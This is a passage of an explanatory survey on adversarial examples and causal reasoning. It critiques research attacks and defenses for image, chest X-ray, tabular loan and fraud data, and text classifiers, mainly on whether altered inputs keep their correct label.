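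The model has separate sub-networks for the digit Y, the style Z and the manipulation M, and another network that combines them into an image. It classifies an image by using Bayes' rule to compare the ten digits, as described earlier. During training on unaltered digits, M is fixed at zero. To adapt the model to shifted digits, the researchers retrain only the parts that handle M. They have no labels for these digits, so they look for settings that make the shifted images probable when all ten possible digits are considered.

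Without this retraining, deep CAMA did only slightly better than an ordinary network on vertically shifted digits. Retraining gave it a large advantage, even with only 1% of the shifted images. Retraining on horizontal shifts did not make deep CAMA worse at vertical ones, but adding vertically shifted digits to the training data of ordinary networks made them worse at horizontal shifts. In another test, Zhang, Zhang and Li trained deep CAMA on shifted digits, then had it redraw them with M set to zero. The digits moved to the centre and kept their identity, which suggests that M had captured the shift and not the label.

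Most of the gain comes from the retraining, however, and the ordinary network had no chance to learn from the unlabelled shifted images, so a fairer test would have let both models adapt. The method also needs a batch of images altered in the same way. It used half the test set in most of the shift tests, and even if 1% is enough, it offers little protection against an attacker who alters one image in a new way.

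Deep CAMA also withstood the noise attacks FGSM and PGD better than an ordinary network, and retraining it on all the attacked images added another 20 to 40 percentage points of accuracy on digits. Zhang, Zhang and Li say their design excludes attacks that depend on the label and the victim model, so these results don't show how well the model would withstand an attacker who anticipated the retraining.

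Photographs were harder to classify, so the researchers used only airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. With all ten classes, generative classifiers of this type got fewer than half of the unaltered pictures right. On the two classes, deep CAMA scored 88.85% on unaltered pictures, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network with twice as many channels. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, so its accuracy is limited by how well it can generate images.

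They also tested the model on simulated records, and one result seems to contradict Cai and colleagues. When they shifted the co-parents and let the children respond, an ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply. This is probably because the proposition about co-parents concerns exact probabilities. In Cai and colleagues' records every relation is linear, so a fitted model can be accurate even for values absent from its training data. Here the relations were quadratic, and 450 training records were too few for the network to learn how the variables behave outside their usual range. Deep CAMA remained much more accurate. It tolerates a few mistakes in its graph, but swapping several children with co-parents made it perform much worse.

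### Colored blocks and a defense based on masks

Tang and colleagues tested their theory that attacks exploit confounders by planting a confounder in a dataset called Confounded-Toy. Each image shows a triangle, a square or a circle together with small colored blocks. In a triangle image, each block has an 80% chance of being blue and a 10% chance each of being green or red. The blocks are usually green in square images and red in circle images. A classifier that looks at a single block and ignores the shape is therefore right 80% of the time.

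They trained an ordinary network on these images and attacked it with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to half the brightness range so that every attack succeeded. The attack mostly recolored the blocks and barely changed the shapes. Attacking a network trained with their defense, CiiV, altered the shapes instead.

The first result confirms that attackers can exploit a shortcut that a network has learned. It doesn't show that faint noise on photographs works the same way, because the researchers planted the shortcut in this experiment. The second result seems to favor the defense, but people would have to judge the altered images to confirm it. If the attack turns a triangle into something people read as a circle, Tang and colleagues call this poisoning, and the network is correct to answer "circle".

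CiiV shows a network each image through the eye-like masks described earlier, drawn at random around nine centres spread evenly over the image. It also varies the brightness at random. The training penalty relies on the assumption that only the response to a real object grows in proportion to a mask's coverage, the share of the image it keeps. For two masks with coverages α₁ and α₂ and responses F₁ and F₂, the penalty is

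|α₂F₁ − α₁F₂|.

Suppose the masks keep 40% and 20% of the image. If an object produces responses of 8 and 4, the penalty is |0.2 × 8 − 0.4 × 4| = 0. If a confounder adds 3 to both responses, they become 11 and 7, and the penalty is |0.2 × 11 − 0.4 × 7| = 0.6. Training the network to reduce the penalty tends to reduce its reliance on the confounder.

Tang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

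| Defense | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack, L∞ of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.9% | 43.2% |
| CiiV | 86.9% | 43.2% |
| CiiV and adversarial training | 81.4% | 54.2% |

CiiV matches adversarial training here without using any attacked images, but the penalty derived from causal theory contributes less than the random masks and brightness changes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% for an ordinary network, 18.3% with the masks and brightness changes alone, and 23.1% with the penalty added.

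The larger doubt is whether the attacks tested CiiV adequately. Tang and colleagues say that it withstands "adaptive attacks", a term that normally means attacks designed for a particular defense, but AutoAttack is general-purpose. If the masks change each time the network runs, the gradient for one mask may be of little use against the next, and an attack can fail for that reason alone. Attackers usually address this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, but Tang and colleagues report no attack that does so.

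Two of their results make the omission more serious. CiiV normally averages three random brightness settings per image. With one setting, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 57.3%, and with five it fell to 37.9%. They think less averaging suppresses more of the confounding patterns. An equally good explanation is that more randomness makes the attack's gradient less useful.

They also tried attacks that need no gradient, including SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. CiiV lost almost no accuracy under these attacks, but SPSA, as they ran it, was too weak to expose a hidden weakness. It left even the undefended network with 68.6% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, although ordinary attacks reduce that network's accuracy to zero at half that budget. Other checks gave the results expected of a sound defense. Accuracy fell to zero under PGD with a very large budget, and it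 stabilized after about 100 attack steps.

Even if CiiV works as described, it covers only some confounders. Tang and colleagues limit it to fragile local patterns and leave out meaningful objects, such as a keyboard that usually appears with a monitor. They argue that an attacker is not allowed to add or remove a keyboard. That is true if the attacker can only add faint noise, but not for the attackers in Cai and colleagues' experiments or the film crew that puts up false house fronts.

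### An instrument made from the attack

CiiV uses a mask as its instrumental variable. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, use the effect of the attack itself. They compare it to a well-known instrument from David Card's study of how schooling affects earnings. Card used how near people lived to a college, which presumably affects earnings only through schooling.

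Let F be the numbers that an adversarially trained network computes for an image in its last convolutional layer, just before the final classification. An attacked copy of the image gives F + Z, and the difference Z is the instrumental variable. Kim and colleagues look for "causal features", a version of these numbers from which the rest of the network gives the right label despite the attack.

They train two small networks against each other. One, h, receives a disturbance and returns a corrected one, which they add to F before the network finishes its classification. The other, g, distorts Z to make h's task as hard as possible, with a penalty for moving too far from Z. Training with the correct labels solves

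min over h, max over g, of E[error(h) · g(Z)],

with both factors computed from the network's log-probabilities. The corrected features F + h(Z) gave much higher accuracy than the attacked features F + Z.

Whether they are causal depends on whether Z is a valid instrument, and the evidence for that is weak. To be valid, Z must affect the outcome only through the attacked features. As support, Kim and colleagues ran Z alone through the rest of the network, got 0.0% accuracy for all nine combinations of network and dataset, and concluded that Z has no useful information about the label. But a signal with no information should score about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A score of zero means that Z reliably leads the network to a wrong label, as one would expect of a successful attack. An estimator could therefore do well by reversing Z, without finding anything causal.

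Z must also be independent of the confounders. An attack follows the network's gradient, so it exploits whatever the network has learned, including spurious correlations. Kim and colleagues cite the partial robustness of adversarially trained networks as evidence of independence, but a network can be fairly robust even when Z depends on the confounders.

The estimator can't be used directly as a defense, because computing Z requires both the clean image and its attacked copy. The defense instead searches for a small change to the clean image that reproduces the corrected features, then trains new networks to give similar features under attack. Across three networks, three datasets and five existing defenses, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack every time, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. These modest gains don't depend on the causal interpretation being right. They also don't help decide which changes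 preserve meaning, since the tests use ordinary pixel budgets and keep the original label.

### Faces with an assumed graph

For photographs of real people, no simulator can produce the right counterfactual. Cai and colleagues used CelebA, a set of face pictures labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and took a causal graph for a few of those attributes from earlier work. The classifier predicted whether a person was young. CADE changed up to five other variables, including gender and a receding hairline, by up to 70% of their range.

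CADE's white-box success rate against the standard ResNet-50 was 75.8%, compared with 100% for PGD. Cai and colleagues suggest that the graph is incomplete and so gives the attack too few ways to change the classifier's answer. When they tested the same images on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, CADE succeeded 47.0% of the time and PGD 0.5%. The best competing attack, which shifts an image's colors, reached 24.1%. Random changes, made without access to any classifier, succeeded 25.9% of the time on the standard network.

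These rates assume that every altered face is still as young or old as before, and Cai and colleagues report no test in which people confirmed this. In one of their examples, a bald man is altered to look more like a woman but stays bald. They suggest that the network fails because it has seen few bald women. That may be right, but people judge age partly by hair, so a face with a new hairline may look older or younger.

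The doubt depends on what causes the label. Editing a photograph doesn't change the person's real age. But if the label records whether the person looks young to an annotator, the picture causes the label, and changing the hairline can change the correct answer. A classifier that switches from "young" to "not young" might then agree with most viewers. Asking a few people whether each altered face looks young would show how many of the successful attacks actually made the classifier wrong.

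The pendulum results add another reason for caution, because the generator can introduce flaws or accidentally change the label. Cai and colleagues describe the faces as reasonable in appearance, but that is their own judgment, and viewers in *SCOOTER* noticed edits that were meant to look natural. Without either kind of check, the face results show that the edits change classifiers' answers, but not how often the new answers are wrong.

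### Chest X-rays and injected bias

Causal models of images can also help test a classifier when nobody is attacking it. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) studied whether the answers of networks that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, depend on a patient's age or sex. They assumed a causal graph in which each X-ray has five causes: sex, age, race, lung size and effusion.

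For every patient, a generator produces 16 counterfactual X-rays, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. It keeps the disease, the other causes and the patient's noise terms unchanged. Of the two main measures, one averages the network's 16 predicted probabilities and then computes the loss, while the other computes the loss for each X-ray and then averages the losses.

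Suppose a patient has an effusion, and the network gives it a probability of 0.9 in half the pictures and 0.5 in the other half. The average probability is 0.7, so the first measure is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The second measure is the average of −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.5, which is 0.40. The second can never be lower than the first, and it grows faster when the probabilities differ between pictures.

To see whether the measures detect bias, Ibrahim and colleagues made biased networks on purpose. They did this in three ways, each at three strengths:

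- They added a constant to the network's score for every female patient.
- They removed most of the sick men and healthy women from the training data, so that being female became a sign of disease.
- They removed training examples in a way that made old age a sign of disease.

The bias increases in nine steps, starting from the ordinary network. Over three repetitions, the first measure rose at an average of 8.33 of the nine steps and the second at 8.66. Ordinary risk, the loss on the original X-rays, rose at 6.33. The table shows part of the results for CheXpert, one of the two X-ray collections.

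| Network | Ordinary risk | Loss of the averaged answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added bias | 0.444 | 0.501 | 0.594 |
| Sex bias in training, weakest | 0.453 | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Sex bias in training, strongest | 0.443 | 0.614 | 0.699 |
| Age bias in training, weakest | 0.494 | 0.613 | 0.750 |
| Age bias in training, strongest | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.758 |

The counterfactual measures clearly separate a network with sex bias from the ordinary network, while ordinary risk does not. They are much worse at showing how strong the bias is. To three decimal places, the loss of the averaged answer doesn't change between the weakest and strongest age bias. Counting the steps at which a measure rises hides this, because a rise of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.1. Ordinary risk also does well on age bias, rising at all three steps in the averaged results.

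The researchers also propose measures that don't require a diagnosis, such as how often the network's yes-or-no prediction differs between the original image and a counterfactual. When they trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on another hospital's X-rays, the ordinary network's prediction changed in 14.3% of cases. This rose to 15.8% with the strongest sex bias and 17.4% with the strongest age bias, so most of the changes occur without any injected bias. The ordinary network may already be biased, the generator may have introduced flaws, as it probably did with the pendulum, or some of the changes may be justified.

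### Who decides that age is a nuisance

Ibrahim and colleagues treat age as a nuisance variable, but effusions are more common in older people, who more often have heart failure and cancer. Suppose that 5% of a clinic's young patients and 30% of its old ones have an effusion, and that a faint blur on an X-ray is twice as likely with an effusion as without one. Given the blur, the probability of an effusion is about 10% for a young patient and 46% for an old one. A network that gave these probabilities would be using the evidence correctly, yet it would score worse on a measure of stability because its answers depend on age.

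The intervention is consistent with this, because it changes how old the chest looks and keeps the disease fixed. If the generator works as intended, the correct label is the same for all 16 pictures. But intervening on a variable can leave the label unchanged even when the variable is good evidence about the label in ordinary patients. We can use the causal graph to determine whether the intervention changes the label, but not whether a network should use the variable as evidence.

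That depends on what the network is for. A doctor who wants the best estimate for one patient has good reason to take age into account. But if the network is meant to report only what the picture shows of the fluid, so that the doctor can combine it with the patient's age and history, then using age in the network would count the same evidence twice. A hospital whose patients differ in age from those in the training data would also want the network to rely on age less. For their main tests, Ibrahim and colleagues made the disease equally common in three age groups, so using a patient's age group as a clue could only do harm there, though it might help in an ordinary clinic.

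Medical experts also need to check the images. If older patients in the training data had more effusions, the generator might add fluid when it makes a chest look older, which would change the correct label. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their measures depend on the generator being realistic and causally valid, and recommend testing the generator separately as well. Radiologists who read the altered X-rays without knowing the original diagnoses could say whether the fluid had changed, though they would still have to agree on whether the network should consider age.

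## Tables of records: loans, fraud and health data

Changes to a row of a table are harder to judge by eye than changes to an X-ray. A loan application, a card payment or a set of blood-test results usually reaches a model as one row. The columns have different units, so nobody can say whether a change of €50 is larger than a change of two years. Some columns, such as date of birth, can't change at all. Software computes others from the rest of the row, so changing one entry can make another wrong. The right label is also hard to know. A loan officer can judge whether an applicant looks creditworthy, but the label in a credit dataset is often whether the borrower repaid, which nobody knew when the borrower applied.

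Distance formulas work poorly on records that mix categories with numbers. Programs often store a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so "employed" might be (1, 0, 0) and "unemployed" (0, 1, 0). Any two different categories are then √2, or about 1.41, apart in L2. If incomes run from 0 to €10,000 a month and the program rescales them to between 0 and 1, a raise of €1,000 is a change of 0.1. L2 therefore treats any switch of category as about 14 times as large as the raise, while L0 treats the two as equal if it counts changed fields in the original table.

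### One loan record and three changes

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a score and approves those who reach 25:

score = monthly income / 100 − 100 × debt-to-income ratio + 20 if employed.

The ratio is the applicant's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. In the table below, the two middle rows are modified versions of the original record, and the last row is a modified version of the approved record above it.

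| Record | Income | Debt payments | Ratio | Job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €3,000 | €1,200 | 0.40 | Employed | 10 | Refuse |
| Income raised, ratio left stale | €4,000 | €1,200 | 0.40 | Employed | 20 | Refuse |
| Income raised, ratio updated | €4,000 | €1,200 | 0.30 | Employed | 30 | Approve |
| Approved record, now unemployed | €4,000 | €1,200 | 0.30 | Unemployed | 10 | Refuse |

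The stale record is inconsistent because €1,200 is 30% of €4,000, not the ratio recorded. It resembles the loan record that Cai and colleagues called unrealistic, which probably only someone with access to the database could produce. Updating the ratio makes the record consistent and also takes the applicant over the threshold, so the consistent change is more effective in this case.

Changing a loan applicant's employment status to "unemployed" alters a single column, as correcting an age from 41 to 42 would. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) uses the employment change to explain why a small distance between two records does not guarantee that they have the same correct label. The applicant is now a higher risk, so a refusal is probably right. A model that still approved the loan would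 make the invariance-based error that earlier sections described for digits.

### Importance weights in place of an expert

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, start from how an expert might check an application. A loan officer looks hard at income and hardly at all at the number of pets. An attacker should therefore leave income alone and make larger changes to columns that nobody inspects. Their attack, LowProFool, looks for a change r that will

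minimise L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖.

L is small when the model gives the answer t the attacker wants. The vector v holds a weight for each column, ⊙ multiplies each change by its column's weight, and λ sets how much the size of the weighted changes counts. The program follows the gradient, keeps every column within the range found in the data, and returns the successful version with the smallest weighted change.

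Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1, and the model would approve the loan after a change of 1 unit in income or 4 units in pets. The pet change is four times as large by ordinary distance, but its weighted size is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the income change, so LowProFool would choose it. The pet change also tends to preserve the label, since pets have little to do with repaying a loan.

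Ballet and colleagues compared LowProFool with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change in L2, on four credit datasets.

| Dataset | Success, LowProFool | Success, DeepFool | Weighted size, LowProFool | Weighted size, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
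| Lending Club | 94% | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

On every dataset, LowProFool's changes were larger than DeepFool's when measured without the weights and smaller when measured with them. This is expected, because LowProFool minimises the weighted size. The table therefore shows that the search works, but not whether a loan officer would miss the changes. Ballet and colleagues based the weights on how strongly each column correlated with the label, which they thought might resemble an expert's intuition, rather than getting them from loan officers. They also dropped every categorical column without a natural order, so the attack could not, for example, switch one kind of housing for another.

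### Seven properties and the loan record

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, replace the single weighted distance with seven properties. Four have formulas:

```
proximity     Lp distance between the old row x and the new row x′
sparsity      number of columns that differ
sensitivity   sum of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / SDᵢ over the numerical columns
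deviation     √[ (x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ ]
```

SDᵢ is the standard deviation of column i, so sensitivity penalises changes to columns that vary little between people. V is the covariance matrix, which records how the columns vary together. A change that follows these patterns has a lower deviation than a change of the same size that goes against them.

The other three properties require expert knowledge of the data. Immutability means fixed columns such as race do not change, feasibility means every value is possible, and feature interdependency means related columns stay consistent with each other.

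For the loan records, let incomes have a standard deviation of €1,000 and ratios one of 0.1, with a correlation of −0.8 between them.

| Change | Sparsity | Sensitivity | Deviation, income and ratio only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income raised, ratio left stale | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Income raised, ratio updated | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Employed to unemployed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The record that contradicts itself does better on sparsity and sensitivity, because correcting the ratio means changing another column. The consistent record does better on deviation, since higher incomes usually go with lower ratios. The loss of a job has the lowest or joint-lowest score in every column, although it should change the decision. None of the seven properties requires the correct label to stay the same.

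He and colleagues then tested five attacks on five datasets. On the two datasets with only numbers, the attacks changed nearly every column, including almost all 30 measurements in a breast cancer dataset. On Adult, a set of census records, the DeepFool attack changed a person's race in 10% of its attempts on a neural network and marital status in 17%. The other attacks they ran on Adult left such columns unchanged only because they could not alter categories coded as zeros and ones.

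The success rates are easy to misread. FGSM succeeded on 85% of the Adult records against logistic regression, a simple linear model that had classified 85% of them correctly before the attack. The two figures also nearly match on the German Credit and COMPAS data. The attack probably reversed almost every prediction. That would correct the model's mistakes, so the success rate would be about the same as the original accuracy.

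A larger problem is that changing a record can also change the correct answer. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend, DeepFool changed one man's age from 80 to 18, his prior offences from 0 to 38 and his race from "Caucasian" to "Native American", but left his age group at "Greater than 45". The model's prediction changed from "Medium-Low" risk to "High". He et al. cite the mismatch between age and age group as a broken dependency. But an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences might well be a high risk, so the new prediction may be right.

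The same doubt applies to their health records. In the record of a 24-year-old without diabetes, LowProFool raised glucose from 86 to 199, just under the paper's threshold of 200 for diabetes, and body mass index from 30 to 67. The model switched to "diabetes", which the paper counts as a success for the attack, but a doctor who believed the numbers might agree with the model. Glucose and body mass index were also the two most important columns for the model's predictions, and LowProFool's weights should discourage changes to such columns. He and colleagues chose the examples and judged them themselves, using published medical ranges for the health data, so the cases reveal faults in the attacks but can't show how many altered records an expert would accept.

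### Rules mined from a database

Contradictions like the stale ratio are easier to prevent with explicit rules, and Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, find the rules automatically. They use denial constraints, which list conditions that must not all hold for a pair of records. The loan table might yield this one, where a prime marks the other record:

not (payments = payments′ and income > income′ and ratio ≥ ratio′).

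If two people have the same debt payments, the one with the higher income must have a lower debt-to-income ratio. The stale record breaks this rule because it has a higher income than the original but the same payments and ratio.

CaFA, their attack, works in five steps:

1. Mine rules from the training records, allowing each a violation rate of up to 1% so that a few odd records don't eliminate a useful rule.
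2. Rank the rules and keep 5,000, each with one stored record for comparison.
3. Follow the model's gradient to alter the record, keeping categories valid and moving each numerical column by at most a thirtieth of its range.
4. Freeze the column that contributes least to the attack and try again, so that fewer columns change.
5. If the result breaks a rule, let a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions) reset up to half the columns until every rule holds.

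The mined rules may reject genuine records or accept impossible ones. Completeness is the share of genuine test records that satisfy every rule. To measure soundness, Ben-Tov and colleagues took records that satisfied the rules, changed them to break a relation known to hold, and counted how often the rules then rejected them. The table gives results for a bank's marketing data.

| Rules | Completeness | Soundness |
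|---|---|---|
| 51,000 from an older method | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |

The largest set of rules catches every planted error but rejects six of every seven real customers. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose a set of 5,000 rules as the best balance, though it still rejects more than a tenth of real customers. As the rules improved on a combined measure of completeness and soundness, the share of attacks that both fooled the model and satisfied the rules fell from about 78% to about 30%. The attack success rate for tabular data therefore depends heavily on which rules the researchers enforce.

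To keep the mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compare a column only with the same column in another record, so the rules cannot express some relations, such as that the ratio equals payments divided by income. Suppose the only stored record available for comparison has payments of €1,200, an income of €3,500 and a ratio of 0.34. A new record with the same payments, an income of €4,000 and a ratio of 0.33 would pass, although its ratio should be 0.30.

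In the most informative test, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords, and tried to rebuild each page by hand to match the row that the attack had produced. They got up to about 55% of them past the detector. In one case, they made the address one character longer with one fewer digit, and added an email command to code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked, so it was still a phishing page, which they could not have established from the row alone. Rows from the attack that used the mined rules were no easier to build than rows from the version that only limited the number of changed columns.

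### Closeness to the rest of the data

Instead of stating rules, an attacker can train a network to produce ordinary-looking records. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers z and a decoder rebuilds the record from z. Their attack leaves the record itself alone and looks for a small change δ to z that will

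minimise λ × max(score of the correct label − best other score, 0) + ‖δ‖².

The decoder then turns z + δ into a new row. Because it has learned how the columns are related, it should lower the debt-to-income ratio when it raises the income.

To check that the result is ordinary, they measure how far z + δ lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how the numbers in z vary together, and count records beyond a statistical limit as outliers. The "in-distribution success rate" is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of records that are not outliers. These are the results against a standard neural network:

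| Dataset | Attack success | Outliers | In-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Adult | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Forest types (Covertype) | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |
| German Credit | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

FGSM and PGD, which alter the row directly, produced only outliers on the phishing and forest data, so the new method is far better there by this measure. The new method failed on the German Credit data, which has only 1,000 records to learn from. Even without an attack, the autoencoder rebuilt just 74% of that dataset's categories correctly. With 11 categorical columns, about three entries per applicant, possibly including the job, would change before the attacker did anything.

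Two details of the measure make its figures uncertain. Multiplying the two rates assumes that outliers are equally common among successful and failed attacks. If half of all attacks succeed and half produce outliers, the formula gives 25%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The published formula also compares the distance itself with a limit meant for its square. When z has eight numbers, that limit is 15.5, whereas the standard test sets the limit on the distance at 3.9. If the program follows the formula, it undercounts outliers.

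Even a perfect test of this kind would not show whether an altered record still has the same correct label. A refused applicant's record can turn into that of a typical approved applicant without leaving the range of ordinary records. The risk is greater than usual in this method because He and colleagues train the autoencoder to keep the classes apart in z, so a change that crosses from one group to the other may well change what the record describes. One of their six datasets stores handwritten digits as pen coordinates, so anyone could check for this by plotting the altered coordinates and reading the digit.

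### What 53 studies checked

Most research on attacks against tables has concentrated on feasibility. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that introduced such attacks, and 44 of them enforced some condition on what the altered record could contain. Only 11 addressed plausibility, and only 6 addressed semantic preservation, the review's term for keeping the correct label. (The review counts one more study that acknowledges semantic preservation and 47 that ignore it. That makes 54, so one of the three figures must be off.)

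The studies that addressed plausibility did so in very different ways. Some rounded values in whole-number columns and kept values within the observed range, while another measured the distance to the nearest training record. Four studies used "semantics" to mean correlations between columns, which have more to do with plausibility than with meaning.

Methods for preserving the label were also indirect. Sheatsley and colleagues, for example, kept each column within the range of values found in records of the same class. If at least one person who repaid a loan in the data was unemployed, this rule lets an attacker change the employment status of anyone who repaid to "unemployed".

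Gressel and colleagues argue that these requirements are misplaced. They think plausibility should be judged on the original object, such as the web page, because a change that looks large in the table may be trivial on the page. The phishing experiment supports their argument but is less relevant to loans, where the application form is already close to a row of numbers. A convincing test for loans would show loan officers altered and unaltered applications one at a time and ask whether they would lend and whether anything looked wrong.

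### Rules have no direction

A record can obey every rule and still describe something that would not have happened to the applicant. Suppose an attack lowers the ratio in the original loan record from 0.40 to 0.30, and a solver then repairs the contradiction. The solver could raise the income to €4,000 or cut the debt payments to €900. Both repairs satisfy the arithmetic, but they change the applicant's finances to match a ratio that the lender computes from them. In a causal model, the ratio is an effect of income and payments, so overwriting it changes neither.

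In the opposite case, a cause changes without its usual effects. The unemployed applicant in the first table still has €4,000 a month. No rule forbids this, since some people live on rent or savings. But if this applicant lost the job and had only €1,500 a month in benefits, the ratio would rise to 0.80 and the score would fall to −65, compared with 10 in the table. A changed row is rule-consistent if such a row could exist, and causally consistent if this applicant's row would look like that after the change. An attacker who can edit the database needs only rule consistency.

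Rule mining can also turn common patterns into requirements. One of the relations that Ben-Tov and colleagues used as ground truth requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. It holds for 99.8% of the bank's records, but a student can be 40 and married. A bank that enforced this rule would wrongly reject some real customers as impossible, while an attacker could satisfy it by leaving the job column unchanged.

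### When a changed record deserves a changed decision

The record with an income of €4,000 and a ratio of 0.30 may be true or false. If the applicant got a raise, the loan is now safer and approval may be right, but an applicant who forged a payslip is only as likely to repay as before. The two rows are identical, so neither a model nor an expert can tell them apart, as with the upside-down 6 and the upright 9. The lender needs other information, which it could get by calling the employer, for example.

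There is also a way to mislead the model without lying. Suppose half of all applicants have steady work, and that 90% of them repay, compared with 60% of the rest. Suppose too that 80% of those with steady work have a savings account at the bank, compared with 20% of the rest, and that the account itself has no effect on repayment. Then

- account holders repay in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of cases;
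- other applicants repay in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66% of cases.

A bank that wants a repayment rate of at least 80% could meet that target by lending only to account holders. Once applicants learn of this, someone without an account can open one. The new entry is true and consistent with the rest of the row, and the row looks like thousands of others. But opening the account doesn't change that person's 66% chance of repaying, so the approval is a mistake. If everyone opens an account, the repayment rate among account holders drops to 75% and the column no longer helps the bank distinguish between applicants.

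Opening the account is gaming, a change that makes the model's prediction more favorable without improving the outcome it is meant to predict. Finding steady work is an improvement if the work itself helps people repay. A changed record justifies a different decision when the event that changed the record also changed the outcome, so the question is causal. The correlation weights in LowProFool are not enough to establish causation, because the savings account is correlated with repayment whether or not it has any effect. Past records alone may not be enough either. Steady work might only be a sign of careful people who would repay anyway, in which case a new job would not change the risk.

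According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues argue that label preservation is a poor requirement for tables and can even be counterproductive. In their view, an attack is a threat whenever a feasible record gets the attacker what they want, even if the correct label changes. This is persuasive if the label means what an expert would conclude from the row, since an expert would also approve a forged loan application and the bank may lose its money. It is much less persuasive if the label means whether the applicant will repay, since forging a payslip doesn't change that. An applicant who gets the loan by really earning more does the bank no harm.

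In fraud detection, the label is usually easier to hold fixed. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a fraudulent payment that a model accepts after the amount changes from €100 to €101. If the card is stolen, the payment is fraudulent at either amount, and an investigator can confirm this with the cardholder without judging how the row looks. Health records are more like loans. A drop in a patient's body mass index from 40 to 30 may justify a new risk estimate if the patient lost weight, but not if a clerk mistyped the weight, and the row may be the same in both cases.

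## Text: every edit is visible and one word can reverse the meaning

Few people can judge a loan application, but almost anyone can read a film review and tell whether the writer liked the film. It is harder to decide which changes to a text are small, because every replaced word is visible, whereas an attacker can faintly alter every pixel of a photograph.

A reader may miss a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin "e", even though the computer stores a different code. But anyone who compares two versions of a text can find a replaced word, so most researchers who study word changes ask that the text keep its meaning, not that the change be imperceptible. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) list four conditions that an altered text may have to meet, depending on the attacker's situation: it keeps its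 meaning, stays grammatical, shares most of its characters with the original, and doesn't make readers suspect that anyone altered it.

An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label too, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that distinguishes modern English from Shakespeare's. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

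### One film review and five changes

Suppose a program correctly labels this review as positive: "This is a clever film with a satisfying ending." The table shows how many characters someone must insert, delete or replace to make each change to the review.

| Change | Character edits | Correct sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter in "clever" | 1 | Positive |
| Typo, "clevr" | 1 | Positive |
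| Synonym, "movie" for "film" | 5 | Positive |
| Near-synonym, "passable" for "satisfying" | 8 | Positive, but less clearly |
| Added word, "This is not a clever film…" | 4 | Negative |

Any limit on the size of an edit that allows "movie" also allows "not". Limiting the number of changed words doesn't separate them, because every change in the table affects only one word. "Passable" is harder to classify. If the only labels are positive and negative, most readers would probably still call the review positive, but if the program predicts a star rating, the correct answer may have dropped by a star.

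### Automatic checks of meaning

A program that looks for altered texts may try thousands of versions, far too many for people to read, so researchers use automatic checks.

The simplest check compares the original word with its replacement. A program learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word from the contexts in which it appears, then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. But opposites often appear in the same contexts, so their vectors can be similar. If "good" were (4, 1) and "bad" were (4, −1), their cosine similarity would be (16 − 1) / 17 = 0.88. Some attacks use vectors adjusted to push opposites apart, but these still ignore the sentence around the word. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, a film's description changed from "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

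A sentence encoder turns a whole passage into one vector, so it can take context into account. But the longer the passage, the less a single word moves the vector, even if that word is "not". Some attacks therefore compare only a window of about 15 words around each change. Grammar checkers don't catch an added "not" if the sentence is still grammatical.

These weaknesses make it unclear which program is at fault when an attack succeeds. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) describes a model that must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men are sitting side by side, and the second says that two men are sitting down. When the second sentence was changed to "two women are standing down", the model correctly reported a contradiction, but the sentence encoder still rated the two versions as similar. A standard attack would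 therefore have recorded the model's correct answer as an error.

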